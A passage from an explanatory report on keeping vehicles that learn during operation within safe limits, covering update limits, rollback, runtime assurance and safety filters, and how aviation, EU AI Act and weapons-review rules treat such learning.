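Shadow learning prevents misleading data from affecting the controls during the mission and gives engineers time to look for faults before they adopt q. If they miss a fault, its effects carry over to the next mission, perhaps after a technician has replaced the sensor.

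### One fleet, many models

If 20 vehicles start with the same model and each learns from its own experience, the fleet soon has 20 different models, and tests of one no longer apply fully to the others. Suppose each vehicle completes 150 independent trials without a failure. If they all run the same frozen model, that model has passed 3,000 trials, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. If every vehicle has its own model, each model has passed only 150 trials, and the bound is about 2%. The 2% bound also assumes that each model stopped changing before its trials began.

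Vehicles in the same fleet are likely to diverge because each encounters only some conditions. *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) tested adaptation methods for phones and other small devices that encounter only some of the classes their model knows. Many of the methods failed to generalise to classes missing from the device's own data. A vehicle that surveys only sand for a month could therefore become less reliable on rock, while another stays reliable on both.

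Models can also turn out differently after similar experience. In Hwang and colleagues' tests with fog, some methods collapsed in many runs but not all. A fleet using such a method could contain both working and useless models after encountering the same weather.

Engineers can give the vehicles a common model again by averaging their parameters, but the average may not work for any of them. If an unloaded vehicle has learned a throttle value of 1.5 and a loaded one has learned 1.0, the average of 1.25 is wrong for both. It is safer to pool the data, train one new model and test it before installing it on every vehicle. If vehicles must adapt separately, engineers can freeze most of the network and let each vehicle change only a few parameters within fixed limits, which leaves a much smaller range of possible models to test.

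Some divergence can be useful, because vehicles with identical models share undiscovered faults. But engineers can rely on that divergence only if they know how the models differ, so they need to record each vehicle's model version.

With shadow learning, the copies of q diverge, but every vehicle still acts on p₀, so evidence from the whole fleet applies to the same acting model. If each vehicle adopts its own q after the mission, the acting models also diverge, though only between missions, and each new model needs its own tests.

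## How can a system that learns be kept within safe limits?

Many of the faults from continued learning build up inside the model before the vehicle does anything dangerous. Engineers can therefore place separate limits on how the model changes and on what the vehicle does. Limits on learning make a bad model less likely, but even an approved model can produce a dangerous command. The vehicle's action limits can block that command, though the bad model stays in place.

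### Limiting how far and how fast a model changes

The simplest limit on learning is a fixed range for each parameter, as on NASA's F-15. The field robot's single parameter, p, estimates how much acceleration one unit of throttle gives. Suppose engineers know that the true value, p*, lies between 1.0 with a full load and 1.6 when the robot is empty, and they keep p within that range. To accelerate at 3 m/s², the robot commands 3/p units of throttle, so it accelerates at 3p*/p. The largest errors occur when p and p* are at opposite ends of the range, which gives about 1.9 or 4.8 m/s². Engineers can test both cases before the mission, and these remain the worst cases whatever the robot learns later.

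This works only if the range includes the true value. If damage reduces that value to 0.5, p stays at 1.0 and the robot gets half the acceleration it needs.

Limiting each parameter to a range is less useful for a neural network, because many small changes can add up. Suppose a final layer has 1,024 inputs between −1 and 1, and each of its 1,025 parameters can move by at most 0.01. Its output can then move by as much as 10.25, enough to change a predicted probability of rock from 1% to over 99%. Limiting the output directly may work better. For example, a frozen controller could supply the main command, and the learned part could adjust it by at most 10%.

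A cap on the update rate limits the damage a fault can do before a monitor detects it. If p can change by at most 0.01 a second and a sensor check takes 10 seconds to find a fault, the fault can move p by no more than 0.1. But the cap also slows useful learning. After the robot unloads, p takes 50 seconds to rise from 1.0 to 1.5, and the robot accelerates too hard until then.

### Testing updates and undoing them

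Before new parameters take effect, the vehicle can test them on a stored reference set of examples with trusted labels. The pass mark is hard to choose. Suppose the set has 100 pictures each of sand, mud and rock, and the acting model and the candidate with the new parameters both have a true accuracy of 90% on every class. Their scores on the set will still differ by a few points by chance. If their mistakes were independent, a rule requiring the candidate to match or beat the acting model on every class would reject about five out of six equally good candidates.

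If the check allowed a drop of up to five points on each class, it would accept about three in four of these candidates. But a candidate that really was five points worse on one class would still pass on that class more than half the time. A candidate that starts as a copy of the acting model shares many of its mistakes, so chance would affect the comparison less than these figures imply. A larger test set would also reduce the effect of chance, but it would need more labels, memory and processor time.

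To undo a bad update, the vehicle needs a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model that passed its tests. The copy should include the weights and everything else that affects the outputs, such as running averages and confidence thresholds. The software should write each new version to a separate file and check the file for corruption before using it, so that a power cut partway through leaves the old version intact.

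The vehicle can return to its last approved model automatically, but the trigger shouldn't depend on the model's confidence, which can rise as the model gets worse. Better triggers include a falling score on the reference set, a prediction error that stays high, and a parameter that stays at its limit.

Returning to an earlier estimate can also be dangerous. If the unloaded robot's estimate suddenly returns from 1.5 to 1.0, a request for 3 m/s² produces 4.5 m/s². The robot should therefore slow down before it switches back. It should also pause learning afterwards, or the same data could produce the same bad update.

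*Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, by Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, reviews research from 2012 to 2026 on systems that get help, including new models, from remote computers. It treats each update as safety-relevant software that needs validation, rollback and an audit trail. It also concludes that fast safety-critical control should usually stay on or near the vehicle, because a remote service can be late or unavailable. For the same reason, a vehicle needs to store its checkpoints on board.

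### When the reference set is out of date

A reference set represents the conditions in which engineers collected it. Suppose a scratch on the camera housing now blurs every picture the survey vehicle takes. The table shows how the two models perform.

| Model | Clean reference pictures | Pictures the camera now takes |
|---|---|---|
| Acting model | 90% | 60% |
| Candidate trained on blurred pictures | 80% | 85% |

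The test rejects the candidate even though it is much better at the vehicle's current job. An outdated test set can also pass a bad candidate, as a test set with no shell in it would on the seabed survey. Returning to the last approved model solves neither problem, because that model passed the same test.

One remedy is to keep the old set and add a second set of recent pictures, with a separate pass mark for each. Engineers might accept a loss of up to 10 points on clean pictures in return for a gain of at least 10 on recent ones. That trade is worse if the vehicle will need to recognise clean pictures again, for example after a technician replaces the housing.

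The labels for the recent pictures must come from a person or a reliable second sensor, not from the model's own predictions. Without trustworthy labels, the vehicle has no sound basis for approving the update. It can save the candidate for engineers to examine after the mission, but the acting model will keep making mistakes until then.

There is little official advice on what a vehicle should do in this position. According to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Handling change during operation*, developers should ensure that a system responds safely to changes, including changes in its behaviour caused by learning. As of 2024, the document included guidance on monitoring a system in operation but none on defining a safe response.

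### Overriding a learned controller

Runtime assurance limits what the vehicle does, whichever model is in control. It has four parts: an untrusted controller, a monitor, a verified fallback, and a rule for switching between the controller and the fallback. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating engineering and operations, traces this pattern to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. Researchers have since applied the pattern to aircraft and spacecraft.

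*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* explains that the fallback only has to be simple, verified, and able to maintain or restore safety. It doesn't have to do the learned controller's job. A ground robot's fallback, for example, might just brake in a straight line. This approach suits fully active learning well because engineers can verify one braking program without having to verify every set of parameters the learner might reach, which would be impossible.

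Some military jets use the same approach to protect human pilots. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that compare the aircraft's path with the terrain. If the software predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. It can check this by simulating one more cycle under the learned controller, followed by the fallback. If the simulated vehicle stays within its limits and ends in a safe state, such as standing still, the learned controller runs for that cycle. Otherwise, the fallback takes over at once. Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the learned controller, or it could drive the vehicle straight back to the limit.

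### A stopping distance that is too short

Suppose a vehicle moves towards a wall at 2 m/s. It takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.5 m/s². With speed v, delay t and braking a, the distance it needs is

vt + v²/(2a) = 2 × 0.5 + 4/(2 × 0.5) = 5 m

The monitor therefore has to start the fallback at least 5 m from the wall. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the monitor's model of the vehicle, so it can fail even when every part of the software works as designed. If the ground is wet and the vehicle brakes at only 0.4 m/s², it needs 6 m, and a monitor that starts the fallback at 5 m will let it hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

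Engineers can allow for this by assuming weaker braking. If they assume a deceleration of 0.35 m/s², the fallback starts 6.7 m from the wall, which is enough on wet ground but stops the vehicle earlier than necessary on dry ground.

If the vehicle learns how hard it can brake from a sensor that reads 25% too high, it will learn 0.5 m/s² when the true value is 0.4, and the fallback will start too late. A safer rule would let learning lower the assumed braking but never raise it above the value that engineers tested.

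### Choosing the closest safe command

A full switch to the fallback can interrupt a mission more than necessary. A safety filter changes each command as little as possible instead. Given the learned command, u_L, it chooses the command u that does the following:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here h measures how far inside a defined safe set the vehicle is. It is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter uses a model of the vehicle to predict dh/dt, the rate at which h would change under the command u. Engineers choose the positive constant α.

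The inequality, called the control barrier condition, lets h fall quickly when the vehicle is far from the edge of the safe set, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the edge. If the condition always holds, h stays at or above its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt), so a vehicle that starts inside the safe set never leaves it.

For a vehicle at a distance D from the wall, h could be the distance left over after an emergency stop:

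h = D − 0.5v − v²

If u is the vehicle's acceleration, dh/dt is −v − (0.5 + 2v)u. With α set to 1 per second, the condition becomes

u ≤ (h − v)/(0.5 + 2v)

The table shows what this allows at 2 m/s.

| Distance to wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5 m | 0.67 m/s² |
| 7 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 6 m | 1 m | −0.22 m/s² |
| 5 m | 0 | −0.44 m/s² |

If the learned controller requests an acceleration of 0.3 m/s² at 6 m, the filter makes the vehicle brake at 0.22 m/s² instead. If the controller already requests braking at 0.3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. A filter can guarantee safety only if the vehicle can carry out a safe command, and both braking commands here are within the assumed limit of 0.5 m/s². The example counts the half-second delay only as extra distance. A strict proof would also have to account for each command taking effect late.

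A filter can also cause errors in what the software learns. Suppose the field robot requests 3 units of throttle, but the filter allows only 1, so the robot accelerates at 1.5 m/s². If the learning software compares this acceleration with the 3 units requested, its estimate of p moves towards 0.5, when the true value is 1.5. Once the estimate reaches 0.5, the robot will request 6 units to accelerate at 3 m/s², although it needs only 2. The software avoids this error if it learns from the command the robot carried out.

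### Trials on a fighter jet and on boats

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a related system, Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. It blends the pilot's command, u_L, with the command for a backup manoeuvre, u_b:

u = (1 − λ)u_L + λu_b, where λ = e^(−βh)

The backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. The software simulates it to find h, which depends on how close the aircraft would come to a limit. λ rises from almost zero far from the limits, where the pilot has control, to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. The constant β determines how early the software intervenes. This blend needs less computation than a search for the closest safe command.

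The team completed 14 tests in five flights. The pilot tried to fly below 18,700 feet, above 22,700 feet and across a boundary on the map, but the aircraft stayed within these limits. To keep the load on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g, the team simply capped the command. The measured load went past the limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complex than the software's model of it, the same weakness as in the stopping example. The paper still reports a 100% success rate.

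The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the software. Near the floor, the software intervened earlier than necessary. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which Guardrails had no rule to prevent.

A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a reasonable substitute for an unsafe controller, but no learned model flew the aircraft in these tests. Even if all 14 tests were independent and successful, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 19%, which is too high to show that failures are rare. Singletary also runs 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety software.

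Learning can help a vehicle stay within its limits. Aurora Flight Sciences has developed a system that adapts a vehicle's control laws in real time after a failure or a change in conditions. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs* reports that, in tests, uncrewed boats spent 63% of the time in the safe operating zone under manual control, 82% when the system assisted and 94% when it guided the boat. Recovery was 34% faster with assistance and 61% faster with guidance. These results are promising, but they compare the system with manual control, not with a frozen controller. Even with guidance, the boats were outside the safe zone 6% of the time, so adaptation doesn't replace a hard limit.

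### DARPA's underwater vehicle

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded work on runtime assurance for several types of vehicle in its Assured Autonomy programme. *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (DARPA, 2020) describes the first 18 months. When something obscured the camera of a small aircraft taxiing on an airfield, the software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. An underwater vehicle inspected equipment on the seafloor without a map. DARPA reports large savings in time and energy but gives no figures. The programme's manager said the technology needed more work before real-world use.

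Papers from the underwater project give more detail, although their results come from simulations. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) address the problem in the stopping example, where a guarantee depends on an assumption that may be wrong. They trained a network to steer a vehicle along a pipeline at a distance of 10 to 50 m. They then verified the network, assuming that the vehicle's distance and heading were within a range they had checked and that it moved as their model predicted.

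During a run, one monitor estimates the probability that the vehicle is in the checked range, and another estimates the probability that the motion model is right. The software multiplies the two to calculate a confidence level for the guarantee. For example, estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 give a confidence of 0.72.

The team ran 194 simulations, some with a jammed fin. The vehicle had only a 6% chance of staying safe when the assumptions failed. The combined monitor gave a safe moment higher confidence than an unsafe one about 82% of the time, compared with 80% and 66% for the separate monitors. A version that also used data on how the monitors behave together reached 92%. That still leaves many errors, and Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warnings rather than final decisions about safety.

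Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, used a network to detect weak thrusters on a simulated BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle with six thrusters. The network was frozen during missions, and the software responded to its answers with fixed rules:

- If a horizontal thruster loses 10% to 50% of its strength, the software reduces the opposite thruster to match.
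- If it loses more than half, the software turns both off.
- If a vertical thruster weakens, the software gives a warning and surfaces if the problem persists. It doesn't weaken the others to match, because the vehicle might then be unable to surface.

A monitor compares each new reading with the training data and rejects answers it classes as unreliable. It rejected about 13% of answers, and accuracy rose from 84% to 94%. But when it rejects an answer, the software treats the thrusters as healthy, so a real fault could go uncorrected.

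Without these adjustments, 27 of 60 missions with a faulty thruster failed. The adjustments appear to have reduced that number to six. (The paper's text gives six as the number without the adjustments, but its results table indicates the opposite.) All six involved a severe fault in a rear thruster. The network detected those faults within about two seconds, so the weak point was the response rather than the detection. Across all the fault types in the tables, the vehicle's average distance from its path fell from 5.75 m to 1.99 m. The paper's lower figure of 1.63 m leaves out the two fault types that the vehicle couldn't handle.

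*ReSonAte* (2021) describes software that estimates the chance of an accident during the mission. It uses a bowtie diagram, which links the causes of an accident to its consequences and shows the barriers that should prevent them. In one BlueROV2 simulation, a weakened thruster raised the estimated chance of a collision to 25%, and adjusting the other thrusters lowered it to 15%. These underwater estimates had not yet been fully checked against large numbers of runs.

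The risk calculation takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its data are far slower. In tests with a simulated car on a powerful desktop computer, they increased the time for each cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds and the use of graphics memory from 47% to 87%. In the stopping example, an extra 0.19 seconds would add almost 0.4 m to the stopping distance. On a small vehicle, the monitors would also have to share limited processor time and memory with onboard learning.

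*Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025) reports a more recent trial of a learned controller, on a BlueROV2 in Marseille harbour. To protect the vehicle, the team placed the obstacles only in a computer model of the harbour. The trial therefore couldn't show what would happen if the vehicle's sensors missed a real obstacle. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still uses DARPA's underwater vehicle as an example of how hard it is to assure a system that can observe only part of its surroundings.

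### What the limits can't cover

A safety filter can't correct for sensors that misplace an obstacle. If sonar reports a wall at 7 m when it is really at 4 m, the filter in the earlier example will let the vehicle continue at 2 m/s, although the vehicle needs 5 m to stop. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may catch some of these errors. A second sensor can also help, but the same conditions may affect both. In *ReSonAte*'s car simulation, the emergency brakes used radar, so a blurred camera didn't affect them, but heavy rain made the radar less reliable too.

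Some missions have no safe fallback. The BlueROV2 software responds to a low battery or a failed sensor by surfacing, which is impossible under ice. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, and a spacecraft in the last seconds of a landing can't wait for instructions. Engineers can still choose the least dangerous response and verify that the software carries it out, but the vehicle may be lost anyway.

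A vehicle can also follow every safety rule and achieve nothing, for example by stopping in front of an obstacle and never finding a way round it. Engineers can detect this by measuring progress, such as the length of pipeline inspected each hour, and return to the frozen model if progress falls too low. Wrong labels are harder to detect because progress can look normal. The survey vehicle could cover its whole route, avoid every obstacle and come back undamaged, but record all the shell as rock.

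## What do regulators and standards accept?

Many vehicles can operate only after an authority approves their design. The manufacturer presents evidence about one version of the hardware and software, and the approval covers that version. The evidence can include command limits, checkpoints and reference tests. But a model that keeps learning soon differs from the version that engineers tested, and few official documents explain what should happen then.

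### Testing a system that learns from the test

Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs of QinetiQ, a British defence company, write in *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)* (2019) that a conventional test shows how a system behaves only at the time of the test. An adaptive system may learn from the test itself, so the same test could give a different result every time.

For example, when the field robot has just unloaded and still uses its old estimate of 1.0, a request for 3 m/s² produces 4.5 m/s². After three updates, the same request produces 3.23 m/s². If the test allows an error of up to 10%, the robot fails before the updates and passes after them.

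Testers can get repeatable results by restoring the same parameters before each run. They can also replay the same training data in the same order, which should produce the same new parameters if the software has no random steps and runs on the same computer. Replaying the data tests the learning process as well as the model, but only for that one sequence.

QinetiQ proposes a gradual move from simulation to real flight. In its example, a new uncrewed aircraft has to work alongside fast jets:

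1. Everything happens in simulation.
2. The new aircraft's software runs on a development rig, using live data from other aircraft.
3. The new aircraft flies, but the jets are simulated, with their pilots in simulators on the ground.
4. All the aircraft fly, in separate areas, and engineers use the flight data to check their simulation.
5. The aircraft fly closer together as confidence grows.

This protects people while there is little evidence. But an aircraft that keeps learning could reach the last step with different parameters from those it had in the third, so testers still don't have a stable system to test. The operators' requirements may also change during the tests. QinetiQ has a commercial interest in this approach because it runs test ranges for the Ministry of Defence, but the case for keeping an unproven aircraft away from crewed ones is still strong.

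Mathematical proof could replace some of the testing, but Figueiredo and colleagues point out that it requires a complete model of how the system makes decisions, and that testers need full access to that model. Suppliers may refuse access to their software. Freezing a learned model doesn't make exhaustive testing possible, since even a simple camera-based obstacle avoider can face an almost unlimited number of situations.

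### How much of a safety case survives retraining?

A safety case is the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Picardi and colleagues, current practice would require a full new safety case after any retraining, because even a small change in the training data can have unpredictable effects on the model. They propose "transfer assurance", in which engineers keep the parts of the case that the change hasn't affected and reassess the rest.

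Their process starts before deployment, when engineers identify the assumptions the safety case depends on and build monitors to check them. Suppose a classifier is 87% accurate, and engineers accept this because it meets a certain object only once every 10 hours. It will misclassify the object about once every 77 hours. If the object starts to appear every hour, the classifier will misclassify it about once every eight hours, even though the model hasn't changed. A monitor that counts how often the object appears could warn the engineers of the increase.

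Other monitors use context to find likely errors without labels. A car's positioning system might show that the car is on a British motorway, where a 30 mph sign is unlikely. If the car's classifier reports one, the classifier has probably made a mistake.

When a monitor raises an alarm, Picardi and colleagues expect people, not software, to decide which parts of the safety case the change affects. The engineers may be able to keep the model and restrict where the system operates. If they have to retrain, they should choose a method that preserves as much of the old evidence as possible, such as retraining only some of the network's layers.

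Even so, a small change to a network can invalidate much of the evidence. Suppose engineers retrain only the final layer of the seabed classifier to recognise darker sand. The description of its task and its safety requirements could stay the same, but the engineers would have to check the new training pictures and test every class again, because the final layer affects every answer. Adding a class for shell would change the requirements too.

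Transfer assurance covers only offline retraining. It could reduce the work needed for updates between missions, and perhaps for gated updates that people approve. In its present form, it can't support fully active learning, because nobody could assess every change before it took effect.

### What European aviation rules leave out

A regulator can ban a technology, or it can exclude the technology from a guidance document, which then offers no accepted way to show that the technology is safe. If a document doesn't mention the technology, applicants can't assume that the regulator would accept it or refuse it.

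The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explicitly excluded learning in operation from Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024. The guidance applies only to models that developers train offline and freeze by the time of approval. EASA wrote the paper to show applicants what evidence it was likely to expect, and can refer to it in individual certification projects, but the paper isn't binding law and doesn't ban learning in operation. A company with an aircraft that learns in operation would have to agree on some other basis for approval.

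The exclusion fits EASA's idea of "learning assurance", which means showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers can show this for a frozen model because its learning has ended. With fully active learning, most of the learning may not have happened yet when the authority decides.

Freezing a model isn't enough to bring it within Issue 2, which has three other limits:

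- **Authority:** The paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which can act while a person oversees them and can override them. It doesn't cover Level 3 systems, which act with remote monitoring or none. A survey drone that chose its own route without constant human oversight would probably be Level 3.
- **Training method:** The paper covers learning with and without labels but not reinforcement learning. A drone with a frozen network trained in the same way as the one on the satellite InnoCube would fall outside it.
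- **Consequences of failure:** Aviation engineers grade software from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, down through B, C and D. EASA initially accepts models trained with labels only below level B, and models trained without labels only at level D.

A network that moves an aircraft's control surfaces could therefore be unacceptable under Issue 2 because of the consequences of a failure, even if engineers froze the network before the first flight.

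EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-rules website, reports that the rules' scope clause excludes online learning systems and systems that could fail catastrophically.

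Aviation rules require the worst failures to be "extremely improbable", which 120magl defines as less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Authorities therefore rely heavily on evidence about how engineers developed and checked the system, and learning after deployment can undermine that evidence.

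NPA 2025-07 is a proposal that was open for consultation until February 2026. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation. The conference paper *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work in September but doesn't mention a second. EASA's description of the rulemaking task includes makers of uncrewed aircraft among the businesses the rules would affect.

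On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (EASA, 2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, including operations with no person present. The announcement doesn't mention learning in operation. Reinforcement learning can finish before an aircraft flies, as it did before InnoCube's network reached orbit, so adding it doesn't mean that EASA now accepts aircraft that learn in flight.

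A personal blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes the opening chapters of what appears to be the same document. It reports that systems could run in "shadow operations" to gather service experience. If so, a manufacturer might be able to test a fixed candidate beside an approved system, but this doesn't show that the candidate could train on board. The post also describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces a human monitor. This resembles runtime assurance, but overriding dangerous actions wouldn't solve the problem of approving a model that changes.

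### Learned and learning AI in American aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. It treats them as different assurance problems. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods, so it neither approves nor bans either kind of system.

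The distinction between learned and learning AI works well for frozen models and fully active learning. Shadow learning is harder to classify because the acting model is learned AI while a copy of it is still learning. A gated update could count as replacing one learned model with another, if the authority accepts the replacement process.

The industry standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are also writing a joint standard for developing AI in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft concentrates on models trained offline and fixed in use, which regulators are most prepared to consider. It does not provide a corresponding process for fully active learning.

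The draft standard reached open consultation in 2025. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (August 2026) still cites the consultation version, which suggests that the final standard hadn't appeared by then. Once published, the standard would give manufacturers an agreed process, but an authority would still have to accept that process for a particular aircraft.

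### Advice for spacecraft

In space engineering, the ECSS *Machine learning handbook* covers online as well as offline learning. As a handbook, it offers advice rather than requirements, so a customer would have to write any requirement into a project's contract or applicable standards.

The handbook also uses the idea of a "safety cage", conventional software that keeps a learned model's outputs within set limits. For a satellite's pointing controller, the cage might cap the turning command or switch to an ordinary controller if the satellite turned too fast. These limits could stay the same while the model learned.

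A safety cage would be less useful for SpIRIT's cloud classifier. "Cloudy" and "clear" are both permitted answers, so simple output limits can't detect a wrong answer. Engineers would still need labelled pictures to test the classifier.

### Changes approved in advance under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act explicitly allows for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Article 15(4) requires their developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

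A survey vehicle that learns while steering towards what it classifies as rock creates this kind of loop. A developer could reduce the risk by fixing part of the route in advance or by limiting how many training pictures come from places the model chose. Article 15(4) doesn't require either method.

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". If the system continues to learn, changes to it and its performance don't count as a substantial modification as long as the provider determined them by the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

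If the field robot came under these rules, its maker could limit the estimate of acceleration per unit of throttle to between 1.0 and 1.6, and document the update formula and how the robot would accelerate at both ends of that range. Learning within those limits would be a planned change. If damage later reduced the true value to 0.5 and the maker wanted to widen the range, the original assessment wouldn't cover the new values.

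This is much harder for a neural network. A provider can state that only the final layer will change, but this doesn't establish how well the changed network will perform. The provider could require each new version to reach a minimum score on a fixed test, which would make the changes gated updates. The test would still have the weaknesses of any reference set.

The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in effect. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. Whether a particular field robot counts as high-risk depends on its function and on the product rules that cover it.

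Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that future rules take account of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section includes Article 15 but not Article 43. Aviation rule-makers therefore have to consider feedback loops, but Article 108 doesn't require them to copy Article 43's allowance for changes determined in advance. If the final aviation rules exclude online learning, as the 2025 proposal reportedly does, the requirement on feedback loops may apply to few learning systems in aviation.

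The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A military drone that is also sold for civilian work must meet the civilian rules.

### Legal review of weapons that learn in the field

States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions have a separate duty to review new weapons. When they study, develop, acquire or adopt one, Article 36 requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't prescribe a method or mention machine learning.

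Whether a weapon passes legal review can depend on how accurately it identifies targets. Suppose reviewers accept a weapon partly because tests show that it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in 1% of cases. If the weapon then learns from pictures taken in heavy dust and its error rate rises to 5%, their decision rests partly on a test result that is no longer true.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, includes weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review among those to be reviewed. It is debatable whether every parameter change should count as a modification. If it did, a state could never finish reviewing a weapon that learned continuously.

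Reviewers could assess the learning process once, along with fixed limits on the weapon's targets, area of operation and time in use. This makes sense if learning affects only something well understood, such as a correction for wind. It is much less convincing if learning affects target recognition, because the weapon could make more mistakes without breaking any of those limits.

Another response is to repeat the review after deployment, either at set intervals or when monitoring detects a large change. Reviewers would then have evidence from actual use. But if an attack had already gone wrong, they could only prevent further harm. They would also need recordings from a weapon that might be out of contact or destroyed. If 20 weapons had learned separately, reviewers might have 20 different models to assess.

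Freezing the model during each mission and reviewing a candidate model before it takes control avoids many of these problems. The review's reliability would still depend on how well the tests represented the next mission. The review would also take time, which weakens the case for learning in the field if an opponent's tactics change within hours.

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but it reviews weapons under its own policies. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. If a system's operating state changes, for example because of machine learning, the system must be tested again to check that it remains safe and works as intended.

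This requirement suits gated updates, which have a clear point for testing. If it applied after every parameter change, it would rule out the kind of learning used on NASA's F-15, where the software changed its weights 80 times a second. A developer might argue that the original tests had covered the full range of possible weights. That argument would be stronger if only a few weights could change, and only within narrow limits.

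Britain is a party to the protocol. Its 2022 policy on defence AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from 2024, sets responsibilities for the safe use of AI throughout a system's life. The call for human involvement leaves open whether the model may learn. A person could authorise each attack based on a target label that had become less reliable since the last review.

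### Where each learning strategy stands

None of the major documents discussed above has a separate category for shadow learning. The table shows where each learning strategy most likely fits, and several entries are inferred from the document's scope.

| Document | Frozen model | Shadow learning | Gated update | Fully active learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Covered, within limits | Not addressed | New frozen model needs approval | Excluded from scope |
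| NPA 2025-07, as 120magl describes it | Covered, within limits | Unclear | Unclear if the vehicle approves it | Excluded from scope |
| EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 3 | Covers more training methods and greater autonomy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| FAA roadmap | Learned AI | Not a separate category | Could be a new version of learned AI | Learning AI |
| Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | Main focus | Not a separate category | Possible if trained offline | Outside main focus |
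| ECSS handbook | Offline learning | Online learning, if read literally | Depends on where training happens | Online learning |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Allowed, subject to requirements | Not a separate category | May need a new assessment unless planned in advance | Allowed, with controls on feedback loops |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Testing before fielding | Depends on whether it affects operation | Test again after the change | Test again after changes |

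Shadow learning could fit within rules for frozen models if an applicant showed that only the original model affected behaviour. The authority would probably still examine the training software, because it could delay the original model or use too much power, but checking for such interference is a more familiar problem than approving an unknown future model.

A gated update fits existing practice best when people approve it on the ground. The retrained model is then a new design version, and engineers can reuse whatever evidence still applies. Road-vehicle rules similarly require a new approval when a software update affects safety.

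A vehicle that approves its own updates by a fixed test is harder for regulators to accept. The authority would have to approve the test and the pass mark in advance, and be satisfied that the vehicle would operate in the kinds of conditions the test represents. EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may not need its own qualification if people fully and independently check its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified. By the same reasoning, an automatic test that approves updates would need stronger evidence than software that only proposes updates for people to examine.

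Fully active learning would be easiest to justify in a system that has a few adjustable numbers with known limits and responds harmlessly at every limit. The field robot's throttle estimate could meet those conditions on open ground. A network that keeps changing how it recognises obstacles could not meet them, because engineers have no comparable way to test every version it might become.
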